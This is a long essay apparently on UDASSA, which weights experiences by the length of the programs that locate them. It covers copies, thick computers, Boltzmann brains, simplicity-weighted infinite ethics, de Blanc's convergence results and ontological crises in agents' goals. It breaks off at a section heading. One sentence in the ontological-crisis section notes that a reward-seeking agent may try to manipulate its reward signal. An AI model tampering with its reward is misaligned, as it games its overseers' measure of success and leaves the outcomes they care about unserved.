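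Measure can be real even if it is uncomputable, since many facts cannot be calculated. Hutter quotes Solomonoff's remark that algorithmic probability can still serve as a "Gold Standard" for methods of induction. But uncomputability limits the use of measure in decisions. A probability is a ratio of two weights. The estimate of each weight can only rise as the search for programs continues, but the estimated ratio can rise or fall by an amount nobody can bound in advance.

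An approximation can still refute a claim that something takes a long description to locate, if it turns up a short program that locates it. A researcher can also consider only programs that finish within a set time and compare those exactly, although a longer time limit may reverse the result. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* studies predictors trained to imitate the universal mixture for one machine, and shows that the guarantee on their average performance also holds for another machine, but with a different constant. That constant depends exponentially on the length of the interpreter between the two machines, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

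Bauwens and colleagues suggest that a large language model might be used in place of the universal prior, since it assigns probabilities to strings and draws on much human experience. People would then have to agree on the model and its training data.

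## Copies, thick computers and redundant implementations

Programs that locate exact copies of an experience all print the same string, so UDASSA adds their weights. Suppose there are n copies and a program of m bits can locate each one. Their combined weight is

$$n \times 2^{-m} = 2^{-(m - \log_2 n)}$$

so the effective locating cost is m − log₂ n bits. With Hutter's address of 111 bits, 1,024 copies together weigh as much as one person whose address takes 101 bits.

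A single program can achieve roughly the same saving. For example, if 1,024 copies occupy the rooms of one corridor, the program can specify the corridor and read the first copy it finds, leaving out the ten bits needed to specify a room.

The formula requires addresses to stay m bits long as the copies multiply. Christiano assumes this when he says that copying you doubles your total measure, and this is true of addresses given as coordinates. If programs instead select from a list of all N minds, you have 1/N of their weight, and copying you changes this to 2/(N + 1). That is almost double when N is in the billions, but everyone else ends up with slightly less. With a search such as "find the only human among the paperclips", each copy needs an extra bit to tell it from the other, so your total doesn't change.

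### When one copy is much cheaper to locate

Suppose one copy of you takes 100 bits to locate and a thousand others take 120 bits each. Each of the others has about a millionth of the weight of the 100-bit copy, so together they raise your measure by only 0.1%. Destroying the 100-bit copy would divide your measure by about 1,050, even though a thousand copies would survive. Someone who counts identical observers equally would regard this as the loss of one copy in 1,001.

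Copies that arise by chance usually take many bits to locate. A world might contain a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal and a library of every possible book of L bits. If the play is h bits long, 2^(L−h) of the books begin with it, and a typical book has an address of L bits. Finding the play in the library therefore effectively takes L − (L − h), or h bits. This is as many bits as writing the play out, however large the library is, while the instruction "print the book on the pedestal" is very short.

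The same arithmetic applies to Boltzmann brains. If a brain in your exact state has probability p of forming at any given place, a world with V places contains about pV such brains, each with an address of about log₂ V bits. Their effective description length is −log₂ p bits, whatever V is. Since p is tiny, the copy of you that evolved on a planet should keep nearly all of the measure, and enlarging the universe doesn't increase the brains' share. This is a better answer than equal counting gives, but it covers only programs that read a place by its coordinates. A program that searches the world for brains needs a separate argument.

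### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano applied the sum over copies to a simulation of you on a computer two atoms thick. Splitting the computer down the middle produces two computers, each one atom thick, that both continue to run the simulation. Either the thick computer has the same weight as the two thin ones together, or splitting it has moral value.

Christiano rejected the idea that splitting a thick computer into two thin layers has moral value because he could not find a point where the change would happen. Each layer might already be able to run on its own while the two are still touching. Two separate thin computers might also compare their states at intervals and destroy themselves if the states ever differ, and it is hard to say whether this makes them one computer.

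Christiano argued that under UDASSA, dividing a two-layer computer into two thin ones doesn't change the total measure. A locating program can read the simulation from either layer. If each layer takes m bits to locate, the thick computer has a measure of 2 × 2^−m, and so do the two thin ones together. The thick computer therefore has twice the measure of a single thin one. In general, a computer k atoms thick saves log₂ k bits relative to one that is one atom thick, so a computer a thousand atoms thick saves about ten bits.

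Dai asked Christiano to imagine learning that he lived on the two-atom computer. The keeper of the simulation gives him a choice between moving to a one-atom computer and a coin toss that shuts the simulation down if it lands the wrong way. Both options halve his expected measure, so by this calculation he should be indifferent. Most people would surely choose the move, since they would never notice it. By the same calculation, moving from a computer a thousand atoms thick to a one-atom computer is as bad as a 99.9% chance of being shut down.

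Someone who treats measure as a degree of concern can ignore thickness and choose the thinner computer, but then the number of pointers no longer determines their choice.

### Following the computer instead of pointing at its atoms

A commenter on Christiano's post replied that thickness matters only if the locating program is a plain set of coordinates. The program could instead find the computer early in its history and then follow it through time. Suppose you run on a two-layer computer that will lose one layer if a coin lands on heads. If programs locate you by coordinates, half as many of them will find you after heads as after tails, so you should expect tails at odds of 2 to 1. A program that follows the computer needs hardly any change to follow the thinner version, so the odds stay about even.

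If the computer splits into two working halves, however, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half the measure and the total stays the same. Christiano's conclusion about splitting therefore still holds, and Dai's objection is much weaker.

We should expect the program to follow something, because an experience lasts for a while and the Earth moves about 30 kilometres every second, so a program that read from fixed coordinates would soon be reading empty space. But thickness would still have some effect, because the program has to start somewhere, and a computer that was two atoms thick from the beginning offers twice as many starting points. To ignore thickness from the start, the program would have to select from a list of computers, or of some other kind of system.

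Another commenter thought two nearly identical pointers should not count as fully as two that have little in common. But similarity between programs does not affect their weight in the universal prior. Two programs that differ only in their last bit have the same combined weight as one program without that bit, so counting both is equivalent to leaving the layer unspecified.

The commenter also said that most people would prefer a world of different people to one person on a very thick and inefficient computer. That preference is reasonable and compatible with UDASSA. Ten different people have ten different experiences, each with its own measure, while extra layers of the computer add to the measure of one experience. Someone can accept these measures and still value variety.

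### Where one mind becomes two

Bostrom (2006) divided a computer in much the same way in *Quantity of experience*, five years before Christiano's posts, but reached a different conclusion. He first asked whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He called the first answer Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. Torturing someone is no less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists in another galaxy. If the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so on Unification, which counts identical experiences only once, nobody could cause pain. Unification would also make evidence useless in such a universe. Observers who measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 degrees would greatly outnumber those who mistakenly measure it at 3.1, but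 Unification would make the two kinds of experience about equally common.

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, extra copies add nothing, which is consistent with Unification. UDASSA avoids Bostrom's moral objection because a new copy adds the weight of its own address even if infinitely many copies already exist.

To find where one experience becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires. He draws an imaginary plane along the length of each wire, inserts a sheet of insulation there, and then moves the halves apart. Drawing the plane changes nothing, and neither does moving halves that already work independently. The second experience must therefore begin when the insulation goes in. Before then, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow through the lower half instead. Afterwards, the two halves could respond to different inputs.

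Bostrom therefore holds that a thick wire supports no more experience than a thin one, and that inserting the insulation doubles the amount. This identifies the point of change that Christiano could not find. But insulation can be leaky, so there must be cases between one experience and two. Bostrom accepts this and argues that a system can produce a fractional quantity of experience.

Bostrom's clearest case involves a single computer, with no copying. Each of its logic gates gives the right output with a probability of 99%, and on one run every gate happens to be right. If the gates were perfectly reliable, the run would certainly produce an experience. If they were purely random, the run would match the program only by accident. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience disappears at some exact level of reliability, so he concludes that its quantity declines smoothly as the gates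 become less reliable. A system might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind, and its pain would feel the same as anyone else's. There would be less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person suffers it instead of two.

In UDASSA, by contrast, a complete description of the world with the lucky run must specify that each gate gave the right output, which takes 0.0145 bits per operation at 99% reliability. A thousand operations take 14.5 bits, which divides the measure by about 23,000, matching the run's probability of about 1 in 23,000. Once the history of the world is fixed, the unreliability makes no further difference, because a locating program reads what happened and need not check what would have happened otherwise.

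### Backup circuits

Bostrom's account implies that most error-correcting hardware does not create a second mind. If a computer has two of every gate but merges their outputs after each step, only very small fragments of the computation run twice, and no single gate is complex enough to have an experience. If the parallel circuits run separately for longer, they begin to support parts of a second experience. Backup circuits could also raise a fractional quantity of experience towards one by making the computer more reliable.

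Suppose a machine calculates every step on three circuits and takes a majority vote. Under UDASSA, a program that reads the same circuit throughout can use any of the three, which triples the total weight of such programs. A program could also switch circuits between steps, and over 1,000 steps there are 3^1000 ways to do so. These programs don't greatly increase the total weight, because each must list its choices, and the added length lowers its weight enough to offset the number of programs. If a program follows the whole machine as one system, the backup circuits add no weight.

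The essayist Paul Almond thought that redundancy increases measure. If a billion computers simulated you about to see a red ball, and one simulated you about to see a blue ball, Almond would expect red. He answered the objection that identical programs count only once by saying that whether programs are identical depends on how you read them. A switch might be at 11.964 volts in one computer and 11.985 in another. Both voltages stand for the same bit, but someone who reads the exact voltages will find two different programs.

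### The cost of interpreting the hardware

The locating program also has to decode what it finds, and this can matter far more than the computer's thickness. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) imagines that a scientist scans your brain and simulates it together with the room you are in. You and the simulated person talk by video, but neither can tell who is the original. If the original leaves through a red door, he gets a large reward, but if the simulated person does, he is tortured to death. A blue door gives no reward, and if the simulated person uses it, his simulation ends painlessly.

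Leuenberger would take the red door. He argues that a program that has recognised the moving electric charges in a brain is already close to a description of the neural activity. For a simulation, the program also has to decode layers of software. If this takes 20 extra bits, you are about a million times as likely to be the original as the simulation, and he expects the real difference to be much larger. He concludes that such a simulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than a brain. A mind on hardware built to resemble neurons might be more conscious than a brain.

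A locating program might shorten its decoder by reading the simulator's own code, which is also somewhere in the world. That might replace most of the decoder with a second address of about a hundred bits, but an address that long still gives odds of about 10^30 to 1. The more serious objection, which critics raised with the numbered rooms, is that the simulated person follows the same argument, also takes the red door, and is tortured.

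Almond accepted the philosopher John Searle's version of the rock example, in which a wall runs any program under some interpretation, but he gave a mind less measure the longer the program needed to find it. He saw no length at which the mind stops existing, because he thought it would be odd if a mind existed when a program of 10^21 bits could find it but not when the program needed one more bit.

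A commenter in *Taking Occam Seriously*, a discussion of Almond's argument, objected that a real computer differs from a wall because its screen and keyboard always translate its states the same way, whereas the interpretation of the wall must keep changing. Weighting interpretations by length already accounts for this, since only the wall's interpretation keeps getting longer.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the reduction of suffering, builds on Almond's idea on his website Reducing Suffering. He values a physical system p by averaging over every interpretation i of it:

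$$\text{value}(p) = \sum_i w(p,i)\,V(c(p,i))$$

Here c(p, i) is the computation that p performs under interpretation i, V is the moral value of that computation, and w is the weight of the interpretation. The weights for each system add up to 1. One of his options is to make w proportional to 2^−K, where K is the description length of the interpretation. He would also give more weight to interpretations under which the system works reliably, and perhaps to those under which it would have responded correctly to other inputs.

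In Tomasik's formula, the weights for each system add up to 1, so a thicker wire doesn't count for more unless someone treats each layer as a separate system. The formula doesn't specify how to divide the world into systems, so it doesn't answer Christiano's question.

Weighting by simplicity also favours trivial computations. Any physical process can count as a machine with two states if we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. Tomasik suggests such computations may have too little value to matter, but also considers accepting that they outweigh people because they occur everywhere in physics.

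### Large brains and small ones

A program that locates a brain by the coordinates of a point inside it gives more weight to larger brains. A brain with a thousand times the volume of another takes about ten fewer bits to locate. A program that selects from a list of animals gives both the same weight. But the two brains have different experiences, so their decoders could easily differ in length by more than ten bits, in either direction.

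The universal prior could give very small minds far more measure than human ones. Leuenberger notes that the experience of an animal with very few neurons may contain less information than the laws of physics. The shortest program for that experience would then print it directly, without computing a world. If physics takes 16,000 bits, which is about what Hutter suspects, an experience of 1,000 bits could have roughly 2^15,000 times the measure of a human one. Finney's restriction to patterns of similar complexity would rule out this comparison, but then UDASSA couldn't be used to compare the measures of a person and a worm.

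Bostrom is more cautious about infants and animals. Their experiences differ from ours in quality, but he doesn't find it obvious that they also differ in quantity. Tomasik took up the question in *Sentience and brain size* (2009). In a 2012 note, he found Bostrom's thought experiment compelling but was still unsure whether more powerful brains should count for more. Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* compares weighting by brain size with counting every brain equally, and argues that big brains are not just many copies of little ones.

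| View | Exact duplicate | Thicker wire | Error-correcting backups | Large brain or small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDASSA, reading coordinates | Adds the weight of its own address | More measure | More measure | Favours volume, if decoders are equally long |
| UDASSA, selecting whole systems | Adds weight, at a small cost to others | No difference | No difference | Equal, if decoders are equally long |
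| Bostrom | Twice the experience | No difference | Little or none, unless circuits run separately for long | Not settled |
| Tomasik | Counts as a second system | Depends on how one divides systems | May add weight for reliability | Unsure |
| Equal counting | One more observer | No difference | No difference | Doesn't compare different states |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | No difference | No difference | No difference | Depends on the agent's loss function |

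Two of UDASSA's conclusions follow directly from the universal prior. The weights of programs that output the same experience add up, and a simple enough experience gets more weight than a complex one. How much weight a duplicate adds depends on the locating program, as do UDASSA's conclusions about wires, backups and the volume of a brain.

UDASSA can't make thickness completely irrelevant, however, because the universal prior includes both kinds of locating program. Suppose a program that selects whole systems is ten bits shorter than one that reads coordinates. For a computer one atom thick, the coordinate programs then contribute only about 0.1% of the measure, so doubling the thickness hardly changes it. Their share grows with every added layer and reaches half at 1,024 atoms.

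## Adding up value in an infinite universe

The length of the program needed to locate a person can be used to weight that person's welfare, as well as to weight probabilities. Someone who treats measure as a degree of concern already cares more about people whom a short program can locate. This weighting is attractive in an infinite universe because an unweighted sum of everyone's welfare may not exist.

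In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith (2022) imagines infinitely many people with a welfare of 2 and infinitely many with a welfare of −1. Their total welfare depends on the order in which you count them.

| Order of counting | Running total |
|---|---|
| 2, −1, repeated | Rises without limit |
| 2, −1, −1, repeated | Moves between 0 and 2 forever |
| 2, −1, −1, −1, repeated | Falls without limit |

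People could be listed in many ways, such as by height or by age, and no order is the right one. Even with a fixed order, the total can stay the same when people's welfare changes. If everyone has a welfare of 1 and you raise them all to 2, the total is infinite before and after. Killing or saving any finite number of people doesn't change it either. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis" and thinks that anyone who adds up welfare must either solve it or abandon that approach.

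### Weighting each person by an address

Carlsmith had heard people in the San Francisco Bay Area discuss a way out, but couldn't find a written version. He calls it simplicity-weighted utilitarianism. Multiply the welfare wₙ of person n by 2^−ℓ(n), where ℓ(n) is that person's locating cost in bits, and add up the results:

$$V = \sum_n 2^{-\ell(n)}\, w_n$$

If the addresses mark their own ends, Kraft's inequality keeps the sum of the weights at 1 or less.

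Nobody can compute the length of the shortest description that locates a person, so this example uses a specific code. The address of person n is n written in binary, preceded by one zero for every digit after the first. Person 1 gets the address 1, persons 2 and 3 get 010 and 011, and person 4 gets 00100. The zeros show how many digits to read, and the address of person n has 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

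| Persons | Bits in each address | Weight of each | Weight of the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |
| 1,048,576–2,097,151 | 41 | 2^−41 | 2^−21 |

Each group has twice as many people as the one before it and half the total weight, so the weights add up to exactly 1. The people from number 1,048,576 onward have a combined weight of 2^−20, which is less than a millionth.

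Carlsmith's example uses plain binary numerals. He gives a weight of 1/4 to each one-digit number, 1/8 to each two-digit number and so on, and says the total is 1. But every length after the first adds 1/4, so the total is infinite. His objections don't depend on this error and apply equally to the code above.

### Convergence and improvements

If everyone's welfare is between −10 and 10, V is too, and the order in which you add the terms doesn't affect V. If everyone has a welfare of 1, V is 1, and if everyone's welfare rises to 2, so does V.

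The mixed world of 2s and −1s now also has a total, which is the same whatever order we add in but depends on how the people are numbered. The odd-numbered people have three quarters of the weight. If they have a welfare of 2 and the even-numbered people have −1, V is 1.25. If the two groups swap welfare levels, V is −0.25.

The weighted sum also satisfies the Pareto principle, as long as welfare is bounded. The principle is that a world is better than another with the same people if some of them are better off in it and nobody is worse off. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that rankings of infinite worlds should satisfy it. Everyone's weight is above zero, so the sum rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses. For example, giving one more unit of welfare to person 1,048,576 raises V by 2^−41.

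This works only if the improvement doesn't change anyone's address. If the numbers are assigned to places and person 1 becomes slightly happier by moving to an empty place with number 100, his weight drops from 1/2 to 1/8,192. V falls, although he is better off and nobody is worse off.

### Swapping two people

Now let person 1 have a welfare of 10 and person 4 a welfare of 2. Together they add 5 + 1/16 to V. If they exchange welfare levels, they add 1 + 5/16, so V falls by 3.75. The world contains the same welfare levels as before, so the weighted sum isn't impartial between persons. (Exchanging the levels of persons 2 and 3 changes nothing, because their addresses are equally long.)

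No rule can be fully impartial in infinite worlds and still respect the Pareto principle. Carlsmith gives an example of two worlds with the same people. In the first world every fourth person has a good life, and in the second every other person does. The rest have neutral lives. The second world is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody, so it is better by the Pareto principle. But each world contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many neutral ones, so you can pair every person in one world with someone equally well off in the other. Full impartiality then requires you to call the worlds equally good.

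That conflict involves rearranging infinitely many people, but an exchange between two people is a much smaller change. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* describes rules for infinite populations that respect the Pareto principle and are unaffected by exchanges among finitely many people. It also reports a result by Basu and Mitra which implies that no such rule can give every world a number. The weighted sum gives a number to every world with bounded welfare, but it has to treat persons 1 and 4 differently to do so.

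The sum can also depend on details that seem unimportant. Carlsmith describes an endless line of immortal people who all start out happy, at a welfare level of 1. On day 1, person 1 becomes sad, at −1, and stays sad forever. On day 2 the same happens to person 2, and so on. On any given day only finitely many people are sad, yet each person has finitely many happy days and infinitely many sad ones. Carlsmith would rather live in the reverse world, where sad people become happy one by one.

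Suppose we weight each day of each life by the weight of the person's number times the weight of the day's number. Each case where the person's number is larger cancels with a mirror case of equal weight where the day's number is larger. This leaves only the cases where the numbers are equal, which have a total weight of 2/7. Carlsmith's sad world is therefore worth −2/7 and its reverse is worth 2/7, which agrees with his preference. But if each person becomes sad one day later, the sad world is worth 2/7 and the ranking reverses.

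### When welfare has no upper limit

The weighted sum can still be infinite if some people's welfare is high enough. If person n has a welfare of n, each group in the table adds nearly 3/4 to V, and there are infinitely many groups. Making everyone a million times better off then doesn't change V, which is still infinite, so the paralysis returns.

Slower growth is harmless with this code. If person n has a welfare of ⌊log₂ n⌋, V is exactly 1. With true description lengths, however, the same world has an infinite sum. For example, a very short program can specify person 2^(2^100), whose welfare is 2^100. A program needs only about 2 log₂ m bits, plus a fixed overhead, to specify person 2^(2^m), whose welfare is 2^m. As m grows, welfare rises much faster than weight falls. The same argument applies to any computable pattern of welfare that is never negative and has no upper limit.

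*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a related theorem about decisions, which involves an expectation over possible environments rather than a sum over people. An agent acts in an unknown environment and receives perceptions from it. The agent assigns every computable environment a probability no lower than some positive minimum, which a program can calculate from the environment's description. Its utility depends on the whole sequence of its perceptions. If this utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility also has no lower limit, expected utility is undefined for every policy, so the agent can't use it to choose between them.

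The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. B exceeds any given computable function at infinitely many values of n. For each record-setting program, de Blanc constructs an environment that runs the program and then supplies perceptions worth at least as much as the number it prints. The environment's probability has a computable minimum, so for infinitely many of these environments the utility is large enough to offset the low probability. Each of them contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge. Learning doesn't change this, because these environments can first reproduce everything the agent has seen.

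De Blanc thinks the simplest remedy may be to bound the utility function. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) had earlier shown, in a simpler setting, that a computable utility function has convergent expectations only if it is bounded. An agent could also consider fewer environments, or value something other than its perceptions. An uncomputable utility function can work too. If utility equals the description length of the agent's perceptions, it is unbounded but has a finite expectation.

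Even when every policy has a finite value, there may be no best one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper therefore requires the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future must make very little difference to utility.

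For sums over people, Carlsmith reports a defence that came from discussion with Christiano. On this defence, the locating program should specify moments of experience instead of whole lives, and perhaps a single moment can't contain unlimited pleasure. If so, the sum converges even for immortal people, since all their moments together have a weight of at most 1. Carlsmith calls this a dodge and asks how anyone could be sure what fits inside an experience. A fallback is that more intense pleasures might be correspondingly harder to specify. That seems weaker, because an enormous quantity such as 2^(2^100) can have a very short description.

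### Where the numbering starts

A homogeneous universe has no first person and no centre, so the reference machine in effect decides who is near number 1.

The choice of origin can matter a lot. Suppose we use the code above to weight people by the year in which they live. If we count from this year, someone living in year 1,000 of that count has 1/262,144 of the weight of someone alive now. If we count from the big bang, about 13.8 billion years ago, this year and every later year until year 17.2 billion have 67-bit addresses, so people living three billion years from now have the same weight as we do.

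The weights fall much more slowly than under exponential discounting. Between year 1,000 and year 1,000,000 they fall by a factor of about a million, while a discount of 1% a year would reduce them by a factor of about 10^4360. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that exponential discounting avoids infinitarian paralysis but greatly weakens the case for longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. Locating cost also weakens that case a great deal if we count years from today, but hardly at all if we count from the big bang.

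People near simple landmarks could also count for more. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, points out that if your chance of being someone depends on how easy they are to locate, you were more likely to be George Washington, the first president, than the fourth child of an obscure slave family in South Carolina. If moral weight depends on ease of location, Washington's welfare matters more than the child's. Tomasik calls the moral version "repugnant" because he thinks the same computation should count equally however hard it is to locate.

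The commentator drnickbone replied that "president" is too complex a concept to appear in a short program, which would probably use simple physical measures instead. Tomasik answered that this only changes who is favoured, since person number 1,000,000,000 on some list has a shorter description than person number 1,842,017,023.

In an infinite universe, an expression such as "the largest galaxy" may not refer to anything, since there may always be a larger one elsewhere. A program then needs bits to specify the landmark's location. But once it has found the landmark, it needs few extra bits to locate people nearby. If it takes 50 bits to find a landmark and 10 more to find someone beside it, that person has about a trillion times the weight of someone whose address takes 100 bits.

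The differences are probably much smaller among people alive on Earth today, because their addresses share most of their bits, including the 78 bits for the Sun and the Earth in Hutter's address. This makes the rule less disturbing in practice, but people on distant planets could still count for almost nothing.

### Rules that compare growing regions

Other proposals weight everyone equally but do not assign each world a number. Overtaking rules add up welfare generation by generation. One world is at least as good as another if, from some generation on, its running total is always at least as high. Vallentyne and Kagan's rule, which Carlsmith describes, uses space as well as time. It compares the welfare inside a region that grows at the same rate in every direction from a starting place. One world is better than another if the welfare inside the region eventually stays higher by more than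 some fixed amount, wherever the region starts.

These rules need an order or a distance, but the spatial rule needs no special origin. Swapping two people's welfare doesn't change the result, since the growing region eventually includes both people. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, many ways of extending total welfare to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed. The weighted sum doesn't, because people within that part still have unequal weights.

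But the spatial rule can't compare some worlds. Suppose an endless line of places has a welfare of 100 at one place, −1 at every place to its left, and 1 at every place to its right. The rule doesn't determine whether this world is better than one where every place has 0, because the result depends on where the region starts. If it starts far enough to the left, its total stays negative however far it expands, and if it starts on the right, its total stays positive.

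Carlsmith also objects that the rule cares about spacing. Given an endless line of happy planets, pulling them all an inch closer together would be worth adding any finite number of hellish worlds, though nobody on the planets would notice the change. Locating cost has the same fault, and has it even in finite worlds. Suppose only four people exist, all with a welfare of 1, in places 100 to 103. Moving them to places 1 to 4 multiplies V by 1,600 without improving anyone's life. (A program that listed people instead of places would not reward the move.)

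Bostrom's paper "Infinite Ethics" covers a wider range of remedies, which *Infinities In Ethics* sorts by whether they change the values we add, how we add them, or how we use the result to choose an action. Discounting people by distance or by locating cost is a remedy of the first kind. A remedy of the second kind uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. This lets us weight people equally but requires another arbitrary choice, of a mathematical object called an ultrafilter. Carlsmith's example is a world with welfare levels 2, 2, −2, 2, −2, ..., whose running total alternates between 2 and 4. Depending on the ultrafilter, this world is either twice or four times as good as a world containing one person at welfare level 1.

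*Population ethics in an infinite universe* proposes another alternative, which is to take averages over space and time. Carlsmith objects to limiting averages in general because helping finitely many people never changes them.

### Whether unequal concern is unavoidable

Carlsmith's main objection to locating cost is moral. He thinks it looks like prejudice to give one person 27 times the weight of an identical person a few doors down, as in the numbered rooms. The infinite case is worse. If person 1 has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has −1, V is exactly zero, so one happy life makes up for infinitely many unhappy ones. If only the people from number 1,048,576 onward are at −1, a gain of two millionths of a unit for person 1 would offset all of their suffering.

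Defenders can reply that the weights must be unequal for the sum to converge, just as the probabilities of being each of infinitely many copies must be unequal. As a commenter on *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* pointed out, there is no uniform distribution over the whole numbers.

The reply is correct, and it has consequences beyond the rooms. However slowly the weights decline, some finite group of people must have all but a millionth of the total weight. With the code above, that group is the first 1,048,575 people. A flatter code could expand the group to a trillion trillion people, but infinitely many others would still share the last millionth.

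But the reply doesn't justify these particular weights. Convergence doesn't require person 1 to count four times as much as person 2, and a code could give the first trillion people equal weights before the weights decline. The reply also doesn't explain why four people in a finite world should count unequally, since any finite sum converges. A defender could apply the weights only in infinite worlds, but then how much your neighbour matters would depend on whether space is infinite. Finally, the reply doesn't work against someone who no longer demands a single number and accepts that some worlds can't be compared.

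### When Boltzmann brains outweigh people

The same weights limit the influence of Boltzmann brains. Whether a very large number of brains outweighs one ordinary person depends on the number and on the length of each brain's address. Let the ordinary person have an address of s bits, and let N brains in the same state have addresses of m bits each. If the physics that produces the brains takes d extra bits to describe, the odds in favour of being a brain are

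$$N \times 2^{-(m-s)-d}$$

The brains therefore lose when m − s + d is greater than log₂ N.

*Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* compares a simple universe that contains one copy of your experiences with a universe whose laws take 20 more bits to describe but which contains 10^100 copies. Someone who counts every copy equally and favours theories with more copies would prefer the larger universe by about 10^94 to 1. Under locating cost, picking out one of the N = 10^100 copies takes log₂ N bits, or about 332. The table uses Hutter's figure of 111 bits for the ordinary address.

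| Bits in each brain's address | Odds |
|---:|---|
| 333, the shortest possible for so many | About 10^27 to 1 for the brains |
| 423 | About even |
| 443 | About a million to 1 against |
| 1,000 | About 10^174 to 1 against |

At 443 bits, each brain's address is log₂ N bits longer than the ordinary person's, so the number of brains cancels out of their total weight and only the 20 bits of extra physics remain. This happens whenever defining a list of the brains takes as many bits as locating the ordinary person, and picking one brain from the list takes log₂ N more.

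A real list would give the brains much less weight. It could include only brain-like fluctuations, skipping the empty space that coordinates have to cover, but hardly any of these fluctuations would be in your exact state. If a fraction r of them were, and the list took b bits to define, your copies on it would have a total weight of r × 2^−b, however long the list. To list only brains in your state, the program would have to describe that state, which takes at least as many bits as printing your experience directly. Müller reaches a similar conclusion without counting brains.

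The post calls this resolution appealing but raises a concern about a side effect. People who use Ockham's razor usually insist that it doesn't penalise a theory for having billions of stars. If locating yourself takes bits, part of that bit count looks like the logarithm of the number of stars, and the post leaves open whether this is "a bug or a feature".

When we add up value, brains in other states matter too, so the rarity of your own state no longer helps. But the number of those brains can still cancel out. Suppose one program lists all minds in the order they form, and a program 20 bits longer lists only those that formed by chance. If both then use the code above, the second list has about a millionth of the weight of the first, even if it never ends. Through that list, endless brains in agony, at −1 each, would lower the total only as much as if the first mind on the first list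 lost two millionths of a unit.

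## Picking out a valued object by its shortest description

An agent can lose track of what it values when it changes its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum model, which may not mention atoms at all, its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

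AIXI never has this problem, because it seeks a reward in its own input, which has the same form whatever model it uses. De Blanc finds that unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about changes in the world. A reward signal only stands in for those changes, so the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

Locating programs offer another way to transfer a goal from an old model to a new physical one. The programmers list examples from the old model, such as the times when the room had the right temperature. The new model is a world program, and the agent takes the shortest locating program that reads it and matches every example. The agent then uses that locating program to judge new cases.

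### Translating a goal by matching two models

De Blanc's own solution doesn't measure the length of any program. It looks for a map φ that gives, for each state s of the new model, a probability for each state o of the old one. The old utility function U₀ then determines a new one:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

To find φ, de Blanc also needs a map back from the old model to the new. You can then predict an action's effect in the new model indirectly, by translating the present state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The maps are good if this gives nearly the same forecast as applying the action directly in the new model, if the same holds when you start from the old model, and if both models predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures the disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits of surprise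 from forecasting with the wrong probabilities. The divergence depends only on the forecasts, so a complicated map scores the same as a simple one that forecasts equally well.

He tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A computer search started from random values and gradually adjusted the two maps. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the middle place about evenly between the two old inner places. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the second place from the left, the same map would have given the second place in the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

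De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, each on or off, has 2^1,048,576 possible states, and φ needs a column of probabilities for each one. By contrast, a program that locates an object can be a few lines long no matter how many states the world has.

### A glider in the Game of Life

Suppose a grid of that size runs by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. No objects appear in the rules, but some patterns keep their identity as they move. The most common is the glider, which fits in a three-by-three box. It returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal (LifeWiki, *Glider*).

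Suppose an agent used to model the world as a board with one moving object, which it still values. The agent now models the world as a grid with rules, and it has a list of the object's positions at each of 1,000 steps. The object was a glider, and a locating program has to find it in the grid.

The program could contain a list of the positions. Each position takes 10 bits for the row and 10 for the column, so 1,000 positions take 20,000 bits. This program does not give the position at step 1,001.

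A description that uses a rule of motion is far shorter. It needs 20 bits for the starting position, two to choose among four diagonal directions and two for the stage of the four-step cycle. The rule itself follows these 24 bits and moves the pointer one cell along the diagonal every four steps, or 250 cells in all.

A program could also find the glider by searching for its pattern. There are 512 ways to fill a three-by-three box, so nine bits specify one stage of the glider. The program can obtain the other stages by running the rules of Life. If the grid contains only one glider, the program doesn't need to be given its starting position. If there are 16, choosing one takes four more bits.

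Both short programs reproduce all 1,000 positions. Which is shorter depends on how many bits the reference machine needs to encode "move diagonally" and "search the grid".

### What the two rules do after a collision

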